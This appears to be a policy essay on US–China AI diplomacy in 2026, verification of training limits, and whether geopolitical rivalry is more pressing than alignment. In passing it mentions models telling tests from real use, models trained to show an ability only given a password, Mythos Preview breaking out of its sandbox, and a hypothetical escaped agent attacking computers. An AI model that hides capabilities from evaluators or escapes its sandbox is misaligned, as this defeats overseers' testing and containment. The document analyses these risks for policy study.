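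These methods are much better at checking what a country has declared than at finding what it has left out. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. An AI agreement would face the same problem, so it would need help from spies and employees willing to report their own government.

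A limit on what models can do would be even harder to check. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a developer can train one to show an ability only when given a password.

### How long could checks keep up with better algorithms?

Better algorithms gradually make cheating easier. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a government has hidden 5,000 H100 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run would take about 19 months to reach the limit. Suppose also that inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the site each month of the run, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two thirds each year.

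| Years after the agreement | Time to train the banned model | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 months | 1% |
| 1 | 6 months | 24% |
| 2 | 2 months | 62% |
| 3 | 3 weeks | 85% |

Governments could lower the training limit by two thirds each year to keep pace. But after six years, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in four days, so inspectors would need the ever-wider surveillance that Toner warns of. A state could also obey the limit and still get more from its models by letting them work longer on each problem.

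Imperfect checks can be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 4 if both are careful, 2 if both race, and 5 if it races alone. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, and its rival then races too. Cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, on average, which is less than 4 if *d* is more than a third. On the figures in the table, the checks would deter cheating for a little over two years. If racing alone were worth 20, *d* would have to be about 89 per cent or more, and the checks would deter cheating for only about seven months.

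Vaynman and Volpe make the same point in a footnote about their cartel. The cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long, if the advantage is limited, and if the rules don't expose companies' secrets. They assume that the leading powers will reach each milestone in AI at about the same time. They accept that if one state could gain a decisive lead within months, the temptation to cheat might be too strong for any agreement. The people most afraid of a sudden leap in AI therefore have the least reason to expect a treaty to hold, even though they have the strongest reason to want one.

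### From shared research to a convention

The least demanding proposal is for rivals to share safety research. It needs no inspectors, because each side can try the other's methods itself. Deciding what to share is difficult, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. Methods for testing models are safer to share, although a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could reveal how to make them.

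A channel for reporting incidents requires a little more of governments, because using it means admitting that something has gone wrong. It could prevent a disaster if, for example, an American AI agent escaped and began to attack Chinese computers, and Beijing had to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. But a channel only works if people answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments would do better to decide beforehand what counts as an incident and who answers calls.

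Agreeing to slow down is much more ambitious, and which country it favors depends on the form of the limit. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up with America in a few months. A limit on the speed of progress could preserve the American lead, which would make it easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. Either limit would need the kinds of checks described above, and a limit on speed would also need an agreed measure of progress.

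A convention would turn such limits into law for many countries. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed one to govern an intelligence explosion. Timing would be a serious problem for any such agreement. Before an explosion, governments may not believe it is coming, and once it has begun, the leading country has the most to lose by stopping. Diplomats took about 12 years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a convention on AI would probably need a text and an inspection system ready in advance, with governments only having to decide whether to use them.

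### What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Later that year their presidents made the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

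The United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state groups, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, four months after the visit, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

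On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls, which had divided the two sides in Geneva. Four days later at the White House, Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump said he wanted to preserve American leadership.

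The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they are almost identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

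### What happened in November?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should help the two countries avoid misunderstandings. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. This forecast was the most specific public description of the agenda so far.

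Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named several areas for cooperation, including "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The account mentions no agreement on military AI.

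Bessent described an agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The narrower promise would allow a weapon to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained a week later how the agreement would work.

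Xi's general call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But a promise that only one side has announced, with no published text, commits the other side to little. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account makes clear whether officials held the second round of the dialogue, which both governments had promised for November.

The talks have produced a place to meet, a planned way to report incidents and at least one loosely worded promise. None of these limits what either country may build or involves inspection. The rivalry also continued during the talks. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

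### What do Chinese analysts want?

Chinese specialists who wrote about the Beijing summit mostly favoured narrow agreements. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety tests, exercises on AI-related emergencies, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worries that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

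Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to extend the nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia and add more detailed rules. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses were too dangerous. Such an agreement would be more useful than repeating the pledge but harder to check, because neither military will show the other how its warning systems work.

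Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that cooperation be reciprocal. Cai said China would not join a risk-assessment system that America had designed alone, and that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. Cai also opposed a closed club of a few technological powers, which is what Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would be. Chinese officials have taken a similar position in public. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would also talk to America directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", as People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S.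 joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports.

China could still join a small group. Analysts at CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, argued in May that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. Beijing may object less to an exclusive group if China helps write the rules.

### Should America trade chips for safety promises?

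The obvious concession for China to seek in return for limits on AI is a loosening of American chip controls. The argument against such a trade is that chips work for years after delivery, while a government can abandon a promise overnight and its rival may not find out for months. If America sold China three million H200s in return for a promise not to train certain models, and China broke that promise, America would have helped build the computing power used to train them.

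Selling the chips in stages would reduce this risk, because America could stop if inspectors were turned away. Chips from a known seller in declared data centres are also easier to count than Huawei chips at undeclared sites. But the offer may appeal to China less than Washington assumes. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had still ordered few H200s. Relief from the rules on renting chips abroad might interest them more, and America could withdraw it more easily if China cheated.

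Some Americans object to the talks themselves, because a rival can use them to learn what America fears and how it tests its models, or to delay new controls by holding out hope of an agreement. Washington guarded against some of this by keeping chips off the agenda, but China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, where chips are hard to avoid. Bessent thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

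These are good reasons for negotiators to be careful about what they reveal, but they are weak reasons to oppose an incident channel, which reveals little until someone uses it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, favours talks on shared risks because they might make both countries slightly more content with the status quo, and so less tempted to attack. Mueller also points out that many forecasters assume astonishing changes in technology but no change in the hostility between Washington and Beijing. Both countries will eventually have new leaders, who could use channels and inspection methods that their predecessors prepared.

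## Are the geostrategic problems more pressing than the technical ones?

Several researchers think the geostrategic problems are more pressing, but they don't all mean the same thing by "pressing". One problem can be more pressing than another because it accounts for more of the danger, it will do harm sooner, fewer people are working on it, or extra effort would achieve more. A problem can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, an earthquake may threaten a city more than traffic does, but the council may save more lives by rebuilding a road junction.

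### Size, timing, neglect and ease

Geostrategic and technical problems can combine to cause the same harm, so the danger from AI can't be neatly divided between them. Suppose a company in a race skips the tests that would have caught a misaligned model, and the model causes a disaster. Ending the race would have prevented all of the harm, and so would aligning the model. Neither problem can therefore be called the larger cause.

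The geostrategic problems are slightly more pressing in terms of timing. Iran has already bombed data centres, and a war over Taiwan could begin without any further advance in AI. Technical faults have appeared too, as when Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox, but a permanent loss of control would probably require more capable systems. Remedies also take time, though. Diplomats needed about 12 years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, and nobody knows how long alignment will take, so work on the technical problems may have to start just as early, even if the danger comes later.

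It is hard to compare how neglected the two kinds of problem are. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites estimates that at most about 2 per cent of publications on AI concern safety, but this leaves out any safety work that companies don't publish. Defence ministries and think tanks employ many people to study rivalry between states, but much of their work is about how to win it rather than how to make it less dangerous.

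Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for putting more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones. Outside risk assessments, legal liability and anything that slows a race could reduce the risk both of losing control of AI and of people misusing it. Alignment may reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of misuse, because an obedient system is also more useful to a would-be dictator. They allow for exceptions, such as publishing a model's weights, which makes misuse easier but keeps power from collecting in a few hands.

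This shows that social measures would help if governments adopted them, but we can learn less from it about how hard adoption is. American and Chinese officials have so far agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, but not on any limits on what either country may build.

### Who puts the geostrategic problems first?

In 2017, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped develop the idea of structural risk, called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". Slides from a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list safety and alignment among the political challenges of AI and note that competition between great powers makes many of them worse.

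The fullest argument for work on politics and institutions is in Dafoe's *AI governance* (2020), an essay from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It uses the example of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, fast armoured warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. No single person could have prevented these by being more careful. If AI is like this, political and institutional work is the most useful. But Dafoe writes that anyone who expects a superintelligence to emerge suddenly and soon should concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build it. The essay recommends a broad mix of work and does not rank rivalry above alignment.

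Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since put more stress on competition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he responded to a saying among historians of technology, that a new invention merely opens a door, by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". The interviewer also credited him with the view that cooperative AI (systems good at finding and keeping agreements) may be about as important as aligned AI.

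In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper is more critical of technical work. He points out that engineers have nearly solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, since power stations make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to. People still live with the threat of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. Casper thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible will very probably not have been following the best safety practices of the time. He therefore argues that the priorities should be capable governments, openness about what companies do, and preparation for disasters.

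Two things weaken this as a case for prioritizing geostrategic problems. First, most of Casper's proposals are domestic, and a country can hire competent regulators without its rivals' agreement. Second, Casper adds in the discussion under the essay that people are probably already good enough at alignment, and anyone who believes that will naturally want to work on something else. Most of the disagreement between Casper and the essay's critics is about whether that belief is correct.

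Hendrycks and colleagues write that managing the risks of AI is "not primarily a technical challenge". They separate "tame" problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which change with every attempt to solve them. Adding a location feature to a chip is a tame problem, while getting several countries to enforce export controls is a wicked one. But their list of wicked problems also includes controlling AI systems that design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and think people would probably lose control of such a project even with the best existing safeguards. A single world government would also struggle to control it, so not all wicked problems are geostrategic.

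Scholars of international security often treat rivalry between states as the more pressing problem without arguing for it. Rendall and colleagues observe that their field has overwhelmingly studied narrow AI, built for particular tasks, and they call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". Their example is James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Karl Mueller comes closer to arguing explicitly for the priority of rivalry, because he thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than what AGI can do. But his view is about the causes of war and doesn't establish how large the other dangers are.

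Some campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence make the starkest version of the case, which involves three disasters. Nuclear powers may go to war because one fears losing the race. If they don't, developers in a hurry may build a misaligned system that kills everyone. If that doesn't happen either, one government or company will hold power that nobody can ever challenge. A perfect alignment method would prevent only the second disaster. Even responsible inventors probably couldn't prevent the third, because a government would take over their project or a rival would steal it.

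Whether the geostrategic problems are more pressing depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of avoiding each of the three disasters is 80 per cent, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 51 per cent, and perfect alignment would raise it only to 64. If the chance of avoiding misalignment is just 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 13 per cent. Perfect alignment would still raise it to 64, while removing both of the other dangers would raise it only to 20. The campaigners think alignment is very hard, which implies that solving it would help a great deal. They put politics first because they don't expect anyone to find a solution during a race. But competition between states also threatens their ban, since a government that suspects a secret project abroad has a reason to start its own.

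### Do the premises support the conclusion?

Most of these arguments share three premises:

- A safe method protects people only if developers use it.
- Competition decides whether they use it.
- A system that does what its owner wants can still help that owner to attack others.

The premise about use is true, but it applies to treaties as well, which protect people only if governments keep them.

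The premise about competition depends on how much developers must give up for safety, since a race mostly threatens precautions that bring no immediate reward. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that looking for faults and testing containment use chips that could otherwise speed up research, and that thorough human review would limit machines to human speed.

Competitive pressure doesn't always override caution. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that even in wartime, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent. The calculated risk fell below Compton's limit, however, so we don't know whether the project would have stopped if it had been higher.

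The premise about aggression is the strongest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take it further, arguing that a plan to seize power with AGI would normally require alignment, because the plotters could not rely on a system that ignored their wishes. Solving alignment would then prevent a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI but make this kind of power grab possible.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that alignment isn't enough, not that rivalry is the more pressing problem. Similarly, good brakes don't stop drivers from speeding, but that doesn't make fitting brakes less urgent than enforcing speed limits. To show that rivalry is more pressing, one would also have to show that work on it would reduce the danger more than work on alignment would, and none of the premises is about that.

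### How does technical work help with rivalry?

When safety methods are cheaper, developers face less pressure to skip them. A critic commenting on Casper's essay compares alignment to the equipment in high-security biological laboratories, which is worth developing even though some researchers work with dangerous viruses in laboratories that aren't secure enough. The critic thinks some people should make the equipment cheap and easy to use, while others persuade laboratories to use it or argue against the riskiest experiments. Casper agrees that such equipment is good to have, but thinks the leading companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

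A method for building AI safely can also spread between enemies, since losing control of AI would harm them all. A single laboratory that found such a method could therefore make a race less dangerous without anyone else's agreement. In RAND's model, however, safer methods also make racing more attractive.

Agreements between states also need technical work. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development partly because a treaty without means of verification would be "toothless". Researchers would have to invent the seals, records and tests that let one government check another. Dafoe made a similar point in 2020, and added that work on safety and on competition can also substitute for each other, because developers have more time to make their systems safe when states compete less, and competition does less harm when safety is easier to achieve.

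Casper also objects that progress on alignment brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more harmful. That is a good reason to choose carefully among technical projects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that researchers may avoid much of the trade-off between misalignment and misuse by working on robustness, which makes models harder to manipulate, or on "AI control", which aims to use a system safely even if it can't be trusted. They would also like alignment papers to include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the method.

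### Does it help to call AI a security threat?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts forecasts about advanced AI into three groups. People who hold the "dominance" doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower the rest. They must assume that its owners can control it, so for them the question is mostly who wins. Those who hold the "extinction" doctrine expect that nobody will control it. Those who hold the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that people do without giving anyone total power or ending civilisation. Many experts hold parts of more than one doctrine.

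The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. If they are right, ordinary harms such as fraud and lost jobs would deserve more of the attention, and neither a runaway superintelligence nor one state's decisive lead in AI would be the most pressing problem.

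Some geostrategic dangers don't depend on AGI. Dafoe's essay points out that fairly mundane advances in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely. Rivalry between states is therefore dangerous under a wider range of forecasts than loss of control is, which is one reason to put it first. But loss of control could still be the larger danger, because it may be much worse in the forecasts where it does occur.

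Other critics accept that AI matters for security but think that discussing it mainly as a security issue does harm. International relations scholars use the term "securitisation" for the process by which leaders persuade people that an issue is a threat that justifies exceptional measures. How leaders describe a technology can change what they do with it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 partly to a taboo against them. American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953, but not in the Gulf War of 1991, when small ones might have had some military use. Other scholars dispute how much of this the taboo explains.

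If every advance in AI counts as a threat, secrecy, military control and a race all start to seem reasonable. The critics would rather single out particular dangers, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills or connecting AI to weapons. They complain that when DeepSeek released R1, Americans worried too much that it was Chinese and too little that anyone could download it.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view. They want governments to look at AI through "a national security lens", because comparisons with electricity or the printing press hide how much destruction it could cause. Alarm about security has done some good. Worry about hackers helped bring about the American review of new models in June 2026, even though the administration mostly opposed AI regulation. But the same administration's talk of global dominance made things harder for people in China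 who wanted safety measures. Naming specific dangers, as the critics advise, would keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm.

The critique also applies to the claim that geostrategic problems come first. An official who hears that claim may conclude that their country should try to win the competition, which would make those problems worse. The technical description of the danger, in turn, benefits AI companies. Casper notes that it is convenient for them if people fear the AI instead of the company, and believe that all will be well provided the company aligns superintelligence before China does.

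### Two imagined worlds

If researchers solved alignment while America and China were fierce rivals, each government's AI would do exactly what the government wanted. Nobody would lose control by accident or have to choose between speed and safety, but the dangers that come from the owners' aims would remain. A government that feared defeat might still bomb its rival's data centres, and would have more reason to, because it could be sure that the rival's superintelligence would obey orders. Dafoe also expects a state or company under enough competitive pressure to give up other things that people value, such as privacy or equality, for an advantage, just as it would give up safety.

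Some people think this world would soon become safer. Another of Casper's critics argues that greater intelligence can solve most failures to cooperate, so today's institutional difficulties will matter little once AI is far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help monitor arms control and let states make promises they can't break. This would greatly help two governments that want a deal but can't trust each other, but it would do little to restrain a government that wants to dominate, because an aligned AI would help it do that instead.

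If all governments cooperated fully but nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, they could share research, test patiently and refuse to build anything they didn't understand. But if they built a superintelligence anyway, perhaps because it had passed every test they could think of, their cooperation would not save them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that social arrangements can do little to stop a sufficiently powerful system once it sets out to disempower humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues add that there may be only one chance to get this right, since nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster.

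The danger in this second world would grow with time, as better algorithms let small groups build superintelligence. Decades without a disaster could also make governments complacent, as Rendall and colleagues think has happened with nuclear weapons.

The best argument for treating the geostrategic problems as more pressing is that states that cooperate can make up for an unsolved technical problem by waiting, whereas no engineer can make up for a hostile government by improving its AI. But cooperation could end with any change of leader, while a published alignment method is very hard to lose. This advantage of technical work is smaller if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that controlling rapidly improving AI is more like running an institution than solving a puzzle, because the method would then need constant revision.

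Invented figures for the chance of a catastrophe show why the size of a problem doesn't settle where to put the next million dollars.

| | Fierce rivalry | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment solved | 12% | 2% |

If the rivalry between Washington and Beijing is fierce and alignment is unsolved, ending the rivalry would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and solving alignment would cut it by 18, so rivalry is the slightly larger problem. But suppose a grant could raise either the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point or the chance of ending the rivalry by half a point. It would reduce the risk by 0.18 points if spent on alignment, but by only 0.1 points if spent on rivalry. To justify spending it on rivalry, the donor would have to believe that it could raise the chance of ending the rivalry by more than 0.9 points.
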